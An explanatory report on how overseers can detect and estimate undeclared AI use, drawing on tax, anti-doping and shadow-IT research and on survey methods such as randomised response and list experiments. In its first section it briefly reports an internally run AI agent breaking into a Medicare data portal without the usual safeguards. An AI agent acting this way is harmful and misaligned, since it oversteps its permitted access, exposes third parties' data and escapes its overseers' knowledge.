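# Overseeing AI when part of its use is hidden

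## What hidden AI use is, and why oversight must allow for it

Hidden AI use is AI use that a person or organisation should have declared to their overseer but did not. It can occur in offices, in scientific publishing and inside the companies that build AI systems. In each case, the overseer learns about AI use largely from the people using it.

Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary employee of the NSW Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT, a chatbot the agency had not authorised. According to the agency's notice, *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the upload exposed personal data on 2,031 people in a housing programme, including names, addresses, dates of birth and sensitive health information. The agency announced the breach in early October, more than six months after the upload (GovTech Review, *NSW Reconstruction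 Authority reveals serious data breach*, 2025).

Some reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICML explicitly agreed to review papers without large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) but used them anyway, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026).

Staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, heavily use an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the model in its own report. If it hadn't, few outsiders could have known that the model existed.

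The overseer is the employer, journal, auditor or regulator whose job is to know about and check AI use. The user is the person or organisation that uses AI and could declare it, so a company counts as a user when it runs its own models. A declaration is the user's report to the overseer that it used AI, and how. The hidden share is hidden use as a fraction of all use that users should have declared. Two narrower terms are common. Shadow AI means AI tools that employees use at work without the employer's approval or knowledge, as in the Australian case. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, whether or not it also releases them.

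AI use can stay hidden without anyone lying. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, distinguish passive non-disclosure, where people don't volunteer that they used AI but would answer honestly if asked, from active concealment, where they hide it even when asked directly. A direct question on a form should therefore reveal most passive non-disclosure, but detecting active concealment requires some other source of evidence.

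An overseer who looks only at declarations will underestimate how much AI is used and misjudge the kinds of use, because people have most reason to hide whatever would get them into trouble. If most of the declarations a journal receives concern language polishing, its editors cannot infer that the undeclared use is also polishing. Users who declare honestly can also lose time and reputation or face restrictions and penalties, which silent users avoid unless someone finds out.

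An incident in Australia in 2026 illustrates how much oversight can depend on a developer's own reports. On 19 June, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, broke into a data portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, the company's chief strategy officer agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without that email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). This was a security incident rather than a plain failure to declare AI use, but both leave the authorities dependent on the developer's report. The agency's dependence was arguably milder because it could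 inspect its own servers, while a regulator has no servers of its own to check when it wants to know what a developer does with a model on the developer's machines.

Declarations can also be false. The chief constable of West Midlands Police in England repeatedly denied to Parliament that AI tools had played a part in a decision to ban supporters of an Israeli football team from a match. Weeks later he acknowledged that an erroneous claim behind the ban had come from Microsoft's Copilot, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. An organisation can declare only the AI use it knows about, so when staff hide their use, the organisation's declaration can be false whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

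### Forbidden use and declarable use

Some rules forbid AI use, and others allow it if the user discloses it. The machine-learning conference ICML barred reviewers under its Policy A from using LLMs at any stage of reviewing. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, lets authors and reviewers use LLMs if they disclose it, and rejects papers that use them extensively without disclosure. Many other bodies permit AI use and ask people to disclose or label it. Zhang and colleagues' examples include the academic publishers ACM and Elsevier, the freelancing platform Upwork and the Canadian federal government.

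Forbidden use calls for deterrence. The overseer wants as little of it as possible, and since a declaration would amount to a confession, few users will make one unless they get something in return. The overseer has to rely mainly on detection and penalties. (Such use still counts as hidden. Someone who breaks a ban and keeps quiet about it has withheld a fact that the overseer was entitled to know.)

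Declarable use is use that the overseer accepts but wants recorded accurately, for instance to check the references in a passage that a chatbot drafted. Any penalty should be for failing to declare the use, as in ICLR's policy. If a journal's editors mark down every paper that carries an AI declaration, they are treating declarable use as forbidden, whatever the journal's written policy, and authors are likely to notice.

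A single rule often permits some uses of AI and forbids others. ICML's more permissive Policy B allowed reviewers to ask an LLM about background concepts and to polish a finished review with it, but barred them from asking it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. A reviewer might make both kinds of request to the same chatbot within an hour. Stating only that the reviewer used an LLM therefore does not help much, so a declaration has to cover how they used it as well.

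Overseers also choose which uses of AI to ban, and the choice affects what they can see. If a ban cannot be enforced, few people may stop and many may hide their use, so the overseer loses the record that a duty to declare might have produced. Whether a ban is worth losing that record depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Uploading health records to an outside service does damage that declaring it later cannot repair, while having a chatbot shorten a memo usually does not. An employer who bans both will probably learn less about each.

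If no rule applies to a use of AI, there is nothing to declare, so the use is not hidden in the strict sense, even if outsiders can see little of it. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that American and European laws and proposals from 2025 leave it partly unclear when an AI developer's in-house use triggers any obligation.

### Four instruments and three older fields

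Overseers who depend on self-reports have four main instruments beyond the reporting duty. Disclosure incentives make an honest declaration the better choice for the user, either by reducing what the user loses by declaring or by increasing the expected loss from staying silent. That expected loss depends on the penalty and on the detection probability, which is the chance that the overseer finds a given hidden use. An amnesty is a time-limited offer to waive or cut penalties for past hidden use that the user now declares, and is meant to clear a backlog. A safe harbour is a standing rule that protects people who report themselves, on stated conditions, and it also covers future mistakes. A random audit checks cases drawn by chance, whereas a targeted audit checks cases the overseer picks because something points to hidden use.

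Most experience with these instruments comes from fields older than AI oversight, of which tax compliance is the most developed. In many countries taxpayers report their own income, which they know better than the tax authority does. The authority compares their returns with third-party records, such as an employer's wage statement or a bank's record of interest, and audits a small part of the returns. Economists have studied this arrangement in theory and in experiments with real taxpayers. This work produced the standard model of a person who weighs an honest report against the risk of an audit. Wage earners have little room to misreport because their employers send the authority the same figure, while self-employed people have more. A developer that runs its own model on its own computers is in a similar position to the self-employed, because no outside provider keeps a log of the use.

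Anti-doping organisations have long worked with tests that miss most athletes who dope. Many banned substances leave the body quickly, and athletes can time their doping around the tests they expect, so a negative test is weak evidence that an athlete is not doping. The organisations have responded by testing without notice, storing samples for re-analysis when laboratory methods improve, and collecting evidence from informants. Researchers have also had to find ways to estimate how many athletes dope without relying on the number who test positive.

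Shadow IT is the hardware, software and online services that employees use without the approval of their IT department. Most of these employees mean no harm and are trying to get work done when the approved tool is slow, awkward or missing. Researchers therefore study what the unapproved tool does for people, and treat its spread partly as evidence of what the organisation has failed to provide. Hale (2026), in *Shadow AI is actually the symptom*, applies the same diagnosis to AI and attributes shadow AI to failures of workplace policy, tools and training. The Australian upload fits this at least in part. After the breach, the NSW Reconstruction Authority issued guidance to staff on unapproved AI platforms and introduced controls to block uploads of personal information to AI tools. An independent review completed later found that the agency needed to improve its governance, training and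 data security. It is unclear from the agency's notice whether the employee would have used a good approved tool if one had been available.

The roles in the three fields and in AI oversight correspond roughly as follows.

| | Tax compliance | Anti-doping | Shadow IT | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Taxpayer | Athlete | Employee or department | Employee, author, reviewer or developer |
| Overseer | Tax authority | Anti-doping organisation | IT department | Employer, journal, conference or regulator |
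| Status of the activity | Lawful, but declarable | Forbidden, with medical exemptions | Allowed after approval | Forbidden in some settings, declarable in others |
| Declaration | Tax return | Whereabouts and medical needs | Request for approval | Statement that the user used AI, and how |
| Third-party record | Employers' and banks' reports | Suppliers' records | Invoices, vendors' account records | Providers' logs, invoices |
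| Check | Audit of the return | Blood or urine test | Scan of networks and devices | Review of logs, drafts or output |
| Way back for those who hid use | Voluntary disclosure programme | Shorter ban for prompt admission | Late approval of the tool | Amnesty or safe harbour |

### Where the comparison is weak

Anti-doping authorities want no doping at all, whereas most overseers of AI want much AI use to continue. Agarwal and colleagues call AI "a valuable part of researchers' workflows" in the same post in which they announce sanctions for using it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, contribute code faster and run more experiments. Tax is a closer comparison, because earning income is lawful and only hiding it is an offence. But few people give up a salary for fear of filling in the return wrongly, while a careful employee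 may well stop using a permitted chatbot for fear of a mistaken accusation. Overseers have to count that as a loss, so a fall in AI use after a crackdown does not by itself show that the crackdown succeeded.

AI use also leaves no reliable trace in the output. A blood sample may contain a drug or its breakdown products, and undeclared income often passes through an account, but a paragraph written by a chatbot may carry no comparable mark, particularly after someone has reworded it. ICML's organisers say that even their purpose-built check may catch only the most careless use. The lack of a trace also hurts innocent authors, who cannot prove from the text that they wrote it unaided. Better evidence tends to lie outside the output, in providers' logs, payment records and earlier drafts, none of which an overseer may have a right to see.

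AI use is also hard to measure. A tax authority can add up undeclared money and scale each penalty to the tax due, but AI use has no such natural unit. It could be counted in prompts, documents, working hours or people, and its lower boundary is vague. ICML's ban on LLMs had to exempt reviewers' inadvertent use through web search and spelling checkers. Legislators have had the same difficulty. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most advanced AI models, both address internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither defines key trigger terms such as "extensively".

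The hidden share of AI use can depend heavily on the unit used to count it. Suppose 40 people in an office use AI and all of them should declare it. Thirty do, and they each send 10 prompts a day. The other ten don't, and they each send 50. The hidden share is then 10/40, or 25%, of users, but 500/(300 + 500), or 62.5%, of prompts. Both figures are correct, but a manager would see the problem quite differently depending on which one they heard. Neither figure measures how much of the hidden use involved confidential data, which may be what the manager most needs to know.

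Finally, AI use changes faster than the rules about it. Tax codes and lists of banned substances also change, but mostly once a year, and income remains the same kind of thing between revisions. Software suppliers add AI features to products that an employer approved years ago, so staff can become AI users without choosing to. Developers' internal systems are even harder to track. Kwon and Casper expect companies to retrain and reconnect them continuously, without the fixed versions that customers demand, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide for quarterly summaries of internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, and that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public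 announcement. Six weeks is less than half a quarter, so a regulator who relied on quarterly summaries alone could learn of a model's internal use only after the model had been publicly announced.

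## Estimating how much use goes unreported

An overseer can count the people who have declared their AI use, but has to estimate how many more should have done so. Counted in people, the hidden share is H/(D + H), with D open users and H hidden ones. Take an office of 1,000 people where 225 have filed a declaration. If a survey suggests that another 27.5% of the staff are hidden users, H is 275 and the hidden share is 275/500, or 55%. (This treats everyone as either open or hidden. Someone who declares a translation but keeps quiet about a data analysis is both, so a survey has to say which use it means.)

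Surveys are cheap to run, but people who hid their AI use from an employer may also hide it in a survey. Researchers call the tendency to give answers that make one look good social desirability bias. To get around it, they can disguise each person's answer, ask people about their peers, or compare two sets of records instead of asking anyone. These methods all need a large group, so they suit employers, universities and journals, but a regulator overseeing five AI developers cannot work out a meaningful rate from five answers.

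### Randomised response

Randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965, uses chance to disguise people's answers. In a common version, each person privately rolls a die. If they roll one to four, they answer the sensitive question, such as whether they used AI at work this month without declaring it. If they roll five or six, they answer a harmless question with a known rate of yes answers, such as whether their mother was born in the first half of the year. The researcher sees only a yes or a no and can't tell which question the person answered.

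Let p be the chance of getting the sensitive question, q the yes rate for the harmless one, and π the unknown rate of hidden use. The overall share of yes answers, λ, is then

λ = pπ + (1 − p)q, which gives π = (λ − (1 − p)q)/p.

With p = 2/3, q = 1/2 and 35% yes answers, π is (0.35 − 0.167)/0.667, or 27.5%. For example, of 900 employees, about 600 get the sensitive question and 300 the harmless one. If 315 people say yes, about 150 of them were answering the harmless question. The other 165 were answering the sensitive one, and 165/600 is 27.5%.

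The disguise makes the estimate less precise, because a third of the answers are noise. The standard error is √(λ(1 − λ)/(np²)), where n is the number of respondents. With 1,000 people, it is 2.3 percentage points in this example, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 32%. A direct question would give the same precision with about 390 people, if they all answered honestly.

### What happened when researchers tried it on athletes

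*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. Each athlete used a tablet computer and thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If the date fell in the first ten days of a month, they answered a harmless question about it. Otherwise they said whether they had knowingly used a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. About 93% of the athletes approached took part.

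The doping estimates were 43.6% at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games. Drug tests at the same events were positive for 2 of 440 athletes (0.5%) and 24 of 670 (3.6%).

Some of the yes answers were probably careless. Athletes had to tap "yes" twice to reach the questions, and those who answered fastest, who may have just kept tapping, had the highest rates. When Ulrich and colleagues dropped the fastest 30% or more, the estimates fell to 30–31% and 45–49%. The researchers treat 30% and 45% as lower bounds. Most other plausible errors would make the estimates too low, because athletes who dope may have refused to take part, lied, or switched to the harmless question.

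The researchers also tried a second technique, the single sample count. Each athlete read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had a 50% chance of being true, so the average count should have been 2 if nobody doped and higher if anybody did. The averages were about 1.80 and 1.95, which would imply a negative doping rate. Many athletes evidently didn't follow the instructions, so the estimate depends on what one assumes they did instead.

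Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, assumed that some athletes ignored the statements and picked one of the low answers at random. On that assumption, they estimated doping rates of 21.2% and 10.6%. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, used the same answers but assumed that athletes left out some true statements, on purpose or because they lost track while adding up in their heads. They estimated rates of at least 36.7% and 39.9%.

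| | Doping, World Championships | Doping, Pan-Arab Games | Supplement use, Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive drug tests | 0.5% | 3.6% | – |
| Randomised response, all answers | 43.6% | 57.1% | 70.1% |
| Randomised response, fastest removed | 30–31% | 45–49% | 64–65% |
| Single sample count, if some athletes picked low answers at random | 21.2% | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| Single sample count, if athletes left out true statements (lower limits) | 36.7% | 39.9% | 55.3% |

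The two assumptions fit the three sets of answers about equally well, so the fit does not show which is right. In a simulation by Ulrich and colleagues, the random-picking model fitted the data almost perfectly but estimated doping at 11.2% when the true rate was 55%.

The supplement question is more useful. Taking vitamins is legal and hardly embarrassing, and a review of other studies puts the rate among elite athletes at about 70%, so the model's estimate of 8.6% is not credible. This is strong evidence against the low doping figures from the same model. There is also evidence against the high figures. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies that used techniques of this kind, and none of its pooled past-year rates exceeded 15.5%. Ulrich and colleagues reply that most other surveys covered regional or national events,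 where athletes have less to gain from doping. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Petróczi led the team that introduced the single sample count and Ulrich led the 2018 study.

It seems safe to conclude that drug tests miss most doping. It is much less certain whether the true rate at the World Championships was nearer 20% or 45%, and the gap comes mainly from how people respond to complicated survey instructions. According to *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research*, researchers seldom measure non-compliance with these instructions, but where they have, it averages nearly 29%.

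An employer who uses randomised response to estimate hidden AI use should add a control question whose answer can be checked. For example, staff could use the same die to answer whether they opened the approved chatbot last month, and the employer could compare the result with licence records. If the survey gives 30% and the records show 65%, the employer should put little trust in the survey's estimate of hidden use.

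Careless answers also distort the estimate more when the true rate is low. If a fifth of the athletes had pressed yes or no at random, the doping estimates would have moved by less than two points, because they were already close to 50%. If 5% of employees hide their AI use and a fifth of the staff answer at random, the estimate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%, and an employer could believe the problem is almost three times as large as it is.

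### List experiments

A list experiment needs no die. The researcher splits people into two groups at random. The control group gets a list of harmless statements, and the treatment group gets the same list with the sensitive statement added. Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. Since the groups are otherwise alike, the sensitive statement should account for the difference between their average counts:

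rate = mean count of the treatment group − mean count of the control group.

In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) report a list experiment they ran at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. Students said how many statements on a list were true of them, without saying which. The control group saw only harmless statements, about matters such as top marks and plans for summer courses, while the treatment group's list also included having cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT. The control group's mean was 1.821 and the treatment group's was 2.058, a difference that puts the estimated rate of cheating at 23.7%. When the researchers asked the control group directly, 9.6% admitted it.

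Besides random assignment, the method assumes that people count honestly and that the sensitive statement doesn't change how they answer the others. A person for whom every statement is true would reveal their answer to the sensitive one by reporting the full count, so researchers choose a set of statements that hardly anyone will agree with in full. Nguyen and Goto checked for these problems and found no sign of them.

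The estimate is imprecise. The gap between the two ways of asking is 14 percentage points with a standard error of 7, so the 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 28 points. Results for subgroups are less reliable. The rate was about 33% for women in later years of study, 43 points higher than for women who had recently enrolled, which implies an impossible cheating rate of minus 10% among the newer students. Estimating the overall rate to within five points either way would have taken roughly 6,600 students, but the comparison used 924. In a firm of 400 people, the margin of error would be about 20 points, against about 7 for the randomised-response example above, so a list experiment is of little use to most individual employers.

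The same study found no sign that students hid their intentions. When asked directly, 22.5% said they intended to cheat with ChatGPT in the future, and the estimate from the list experiment was 21.6%. More than twice as many students admitted planning to cheat as admitted having cheated, perhaps because the university punishes students only for actual cheating.

Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, repeated the design with British undergraduates recruited through a paid, anonymous online panel. The results were very similar, with an estimate of 21.9% from the list experiment (standard error 6.5 points) and 8.9% when he asked directly. The difference may come mostly from students' uncertainty about what counts as cheating, rather than from lying. A further 9.4% of those he asked directly answered that they had used AI tools and did not know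 if it was cheating. The list experiment has no such option, so an unsure student has to count the statement or leave it out. If most of them counted it, the direct figure to compare with 21.9% is nearer 18%, which removes most of the gap.

The students' own descriptions support this reading. One had a chatbot turn research notes into a first draft and called that cheating "by technicality", while another asked for an essay plan and said it was not cheating. Survey questions about hidden use therefore have to name the specific act. For example, a survey can ask employees whether they pasted a customer's data into a chatbot last month, because they may not know whether that counts as "misusing AI".

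Direct questions sometimes work. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), more than a quarter of students admitted in an anonymous survey that they had cheated with AI-generated code. Of the 15 who had the chance to discuss it in an interview, only one accepted. People may admit a lot if they believe nobody can trace their answers, so an employer who cannot afford a large survey could start by having an outside body ask a direct question and collect the answers anonymously.

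### Asking about peers

Randomisation hides a person's survey answers from others, but the economist Alex Imas says in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that it works less well for people who don't want to admit to themselves that they use AI. He and his co-authors also asked about other people's AI use, since few people mind saying what their friends do.

Ling, Kale and Imas, in *Underreporting of AI use*, surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. About 60% said that they used AI, but they put the share of their peers who did at 90%. According to Imas, the most common answer about their own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer about others' use was four to five days.

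If S is the share who admit use and P is the true share, then (P − S)/P of all users deny it. With 60% admitting use, taking the peer figure of 90% as the true share gives (90 − 60)/90, or a third of users. This estimate depends on how well students know each other's habits. If the true share is 75%, a fifth of users concealed their use, and if it is 60%, none did.

The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* argues that the figures for respondents and for their peers should agree on average, because the two groups are the same population. But The Hechinger Report points out that students often overestimate how many of their peers drink heavily or use drugs. They may overestimate AI use too, because ChatGPT on a neighbour's laptop is easier to notice and remember than a student working without it.

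The wording of the question may also have widened the gap. As The Hechinger Report describes it, 90% of respondents believed that the average student on campus uses AI. If 60% of students use AI, all 338 respondents could correctly have said that the average student does, so the 90% figure is not an estimate of how many students use it. A better question would be how many out of 100 students use AI.

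The researchers then showed the gap to 98 other undergraduates and asked them to explain it. Most mentioned shame or the fear of seeming unable to do the work. Their answers make some concealment likely but cannot establish how much there was, because these students did not know the true rate either. One thought a small group of heavy users had led everyone else to assume that most students were using AI. Imas puts the true figure at about 90%, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on students' laptops while he teaches, but he accepts that nobody has the records to confirm it.

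It seems more sensible to read 60% and 90% as the two ends of a range. *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (Potasznik and Haehn, 2026) uses the difference between people's reports of their own use and their estimates of their peers' use as an "underreporting index", which counts every overestimate of peers' use as a lie about one's own. The gap can also reverse. Imas expects people to exaggerate their own use where an employer urges everyone to use AI. All these figures cover any use of AI, including use that a teacher allowed without asking for a declaration, so none of them measures the share of use that is hidden.

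### Comparing two lists

An overseer who has two incomplete lists of users can estimate how many people are on neither. Ecologists count fish in a similar way: they mark one catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose that 300 employees have declared AI use, the network logs show 400 users, and 150 people are on both lists. The estimated total is

N = (first list × second list)/overlap = (300 × 400)/150 = 800.

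Of the 400 people in the logs, 150 (37.5%) declared their use. If people outside the logs declare at the same rate, the 300 declarations are 37.5% of all users, so there are 800 users. The logs and declarations together contain 300 + 400 − 150 = 550 people, which leaves 250 on neither list. If all 800 had a duty to declare, 500 of them did not, so the hidden share is 62.5%.

The method assumes that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. With AI this is often untrue. Staff who use a chatbot openly on the office network tend to appear in the logs and to declare their use, while those who hide it may switch to their own phones and appear on neither list. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. If the office really had 1,200 users, independent lists would share 100 names. If the lists share 150 because open users tend to appear on both,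 the formula gives an estimate of 800, which is 400 too low.

The estimate can also be too high. If staff assume that the employer already knows about logged use and declare only what they do on their own devices, too few people appear on both lists. Mistaken entries also inflate the estimate. For example, a log that records everyone who opened a chatbot's web page makes the second list longer without adding real users to the overlap. When people conceal their use deliberately, an estimate that is too low is probably the most common problem, so a two-list figure is best treated as a minimum, provided that the logs are clean.

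For published articles, the two lists can be those that disclose AI use and those that a detector flags as AI-written. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles that *JAMA Network Open* published from January 2022 to March 2025. It flagged 195 as more than 10% AI-generated. Although the journal has a disclosure policy, only 15 articles included a disclosure that a language model had helped with the writing, and the detector had flagged 6 of those 15.

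The two-list formula gives (195 × 15)/6, or about 490 articles with AI-assisted writing. The detector caught only 6 of the 15 admitted cases, so it presumably missed many others too. But the estimate is sensitive to the size of this overlap. It would be about 370 if the overlap were eight articles, and about 730 if it were four. False alarms also inflate the estimate. In some months before the tools became popular, the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles. If it wrongly flags 1% of all articles, about 73 of the 195 are mistakes and the estimate falls to roughly 300.

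The estimated share of AI use that goes undisclosed varies much less than the estimated number of articles that used AI. With 15 disclosures, the undisclosed share is about 97% if 490 articles used AI and 95% if 300 did. Wolfrath and colleagues report that only 3.1% of the flagged articles disclosed AI use. Grove's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* gives a similarly low rate.

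Disclosure is far more common in recent economics papers. For *AI and the research assistant*, Fourie (2026) collected 56,585 records from 24 series of working papers up to October 2026. Almost no papers disclosed AI use in early 2023, but about one in five did from July to October 2026. Among papers since 2023 for which he had both disclosure data and detector results, about one in eight flagged papers disclosed AI use.

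The other seven in eight were not necessarily hiding something. Detectors make mistakes, and an author who had a chatbot tidy a few sentences may have had no duty to say so. The Scientist's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* describes a study of journals' policies, more than 60% of which allowed AI for language and grammar.

The detector flagged only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use. About four out of five disclosures that Fourie could assess described using AI for coding, data work, literature searches or analysis rather than for help with prose, and a prose detector cannot find these uses. An overseer who relies on text detection will miss most of the use that these papers disclosed, however good the detector becomes.

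The two-list formula can mislead when, as in these papers, flags and disclosures coincide only modestly more often than expected by chance. If the overlap is exactly what chance would produce, the formula returns the total number of papers, as if every author had used AI. It would return the same answer if the detector flagged papers at random. Among the medical articles, six were on both lists, when chance alone would have put fewer than one there, so those flags did carry information. Anyone who uses the formula should compare the overlap with chance before trusting the result. Where the overseer has a right to inspect drafts or logs, a random audit can test the estimate further.

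### Surveys of workplaces

Most surveys of shadow AI ask people directly, and the figures vary widely. Ling and colleagues note that self-reported surveys of AI use disagree by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. They disagree partly because different people answer them. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) attributes a puzzle in company-level data on AI more to survey design than to economics. A manager who answers for a whole company can report only the use they know about, so company surveys miss whatever staff conceal. Surveys of workers do not have that problem. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a nationally representative sample of workers, which is a much better basis for estimating total use, though not for finding out how much of it breaks a rule.

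The wording matters just as much. Imagine 100 employees, of whom 60 used AI at work last year. Of those 60, 40 used a tool that the employer had not approved, and 24 failed to declare something they should have. A pollster could truthfully report that 60% of staff use AI, that 40% of staff use shadow AI, that two thirds of AI users use shadow AI, or that 24% of staff hide their use. A headline about "hidden AI" could use any of the last three figures. Only the 24% figure describes a breach of the duty to declare, and it is a share of all staff, not the hidden share.

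Companies can choose whichever of these figures helps them sell. Firms that sell monitoring software benefit if shadow AI looks rampant, and firms that sell access to AI benefit if using it looks normal. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* reports a poll of 7,200 adults by Use.AI, a platform that gives customers access to various AI systems. In the poll, 46% said they would publish AI-generated work without disclosing it, while 54% thought that others should disclose. The respondents were adults in general saying what they would do, so the result does not show that 46% of employees have hidden anything from an employer.

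A better source is *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by researchers at the University of Melbourne with the consultancy KPMG. They surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented AI-generated work as their own. KPMG sells advice on AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But university researchers led the study, published their methods at length, and asked employees what they had actually done.

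The 57% comes from direct questions, so it probably misses some people who denied what they had done. But it also includes employees whose employers had no rule about declaring AI, and it counts someone who hid a chatbot once the same as someone who does so every day. An employer would learn more from an anonymous survey of its own staff than from multiplying its headcount by 57%. Such a survey would name the tools, the kinds of data and the period, then ask separately whether staff declared that use.

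## Why people hide AI use, and how to write a duty they will follow

People hide AI use for different reasons, which need different responses. An employee whose approved chatbot cannot open spreadsheets needs a better tool, but one who fears looking incompetent may stay silent however good the tool is. A stricter rule helps neither of them, so it makes sense to look at the causes before drafting one.

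### Causes familiar from shadow IT

Research on shadow IT sorts its causes into motives for using an unapproved tool, conditions that make it easy, and missing barriers. One motive is that the employer's tools don't meet a need. *Shadow IT*, a literature review by Raković, Sakal and colleagues, concludes that people mostly turn to shadow IT for non-routine problems that the official systems have no function for. A ban leaves those problems unsolved, so the employer should also provide an approved tool that does the same job. Company-approved AI tools also commonly fall short of what employees need, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*.

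Slow approval is another cause. ISACA's *Navigating the Shadows* links shadow IT to rigid policies, scarce resources, poor communication between departments and slow adoption of new technology. Respondents to a 2023 Capterra survey, summarised in Splunk's *Shadow IT & How To Manage It Today*, complained that going through the IT department was slow or cumbersome. The obvious remedy is to set a deadline for decisions and provisionally allow low-risk tools in the meantime. Researchers distinguish shadow IT from business-managed IT, where a department buys or runs a tool itself but the IT department knows about it. The same tool can fall into either category. A quick way to declare tools can turn shadow IT into business-managed IT, and the IT department can then set conditions for its use.

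Some people don't know the rule. Capterra's respondents also cited not knowing the correct process for getting new software. Heavier penalties cannot deter people who don't know they are breaking a rule, but a notice at the moment of use might, for instance when an employee opens a chatbot's web page on the office network. Such a notice won't reach people on their own devices. Nugraha, Munir and Dirgantari (2025), in *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post-Pandemic Digital Workplace*, link changes in shadow IT to the spread of remote and hybrid work, where the employer controls less of the equipment.

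Managers also tolerate breaches, or commit them. One cause in the Capterra survey was a team that a senior manager had approved without the IT department's knowledge. With AI, managers seem to be the heaviest users of unapproved tools. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reports a survey by the vendor TrustedTech in which 65% of decision-makers used shadow AI, against 31% of the employees below them. In a Cybernews survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, the figure was 93% for executives and senior managers and 59% for all respondents. The two surveys' figures differ a lot, but both found higher use among managers. Staff who watch their manager ignore a rule will probably not take it seriously, so managers should have to declare first. Declarations should also go to someone other than the line manager, who may have reasons not to read them.

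### Fear of what others will think

Many people are embarrassed about using AI, whereas few are ashamed of using an unapproved file-sharing service. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 180 people who used LLMs, and 112 of them said they had done so secretly. In 37 of the 125 cases respondents described, they wanted to hide the subject of the conversation, such as a health problem, and in 11 the reason was unclear. Among the other 77, the most common reason was the person's own moral doubts (26 cases), followed by fear that others would judge their personality or attitudes (15). One woman hid from her boss that ChatGPT wrote her emails, because her boss might think she was "too dumb to write an email".

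The researchers then ran an experiment with 300 American LLM users. Each read one of six scenarios, chosen at random, in which they had used a chatbot for a task. They rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they would keep quiet about it unless asked, and that they would prefer to hide it even if asked. The table gives the share who at least somewhat agreed with each statement.

| Task in the scenario | Would not mention it | Would hide it if asked |
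|---|---|---|
| General information search | 40% | 16% |
| School work | 62% | 50% |
| Creative writing | 66% | 52% |
| Work tasks | 68% | 46% |
| Academic writing | 70% | 50% |
| Personal messages | 92% | 70% |

The task made a large difference to whether people would hide their AI use, while age, gender, education, self-esteem and frequency of use made no significant difference. An overseer should therefore ask which tasks people hide AI use for, rather than what sort of person hides it. In the work scenario, 68% would not volunteer their use. If that group includes everyone who would hide it when asked, a direct question would lead roughly a third of them (22 percentage points) to disclose it. Only 50 people read each scenario, so each percentage could be off by up to about 14 points.

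Zhang and colleagues also tested why the task affects whether people hide their chatbot use. They asked participants what they thought of using a chatbot for the task and what they expected others to think. In a mediation analysis, expected judgement by others accounted for an estimated 92% of the task's effect on keeping quiet and 89% of its effect on active concealment. Participants' own judgement had no significant effect. In the school-work scenario, 10% of participants had moral doubts about using a chatbot, but 70% believed others would consider it unethical or inappropriate.

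The figure of about 90% should not be taken literally. Participants stated their intention before answering the questions about judgement, so some may have given reasons to fit an answer they had already chosen. One of the statistical model's measures of fit was poor. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and in the earlier survey of real cases, people's own moral doubts ranked first.

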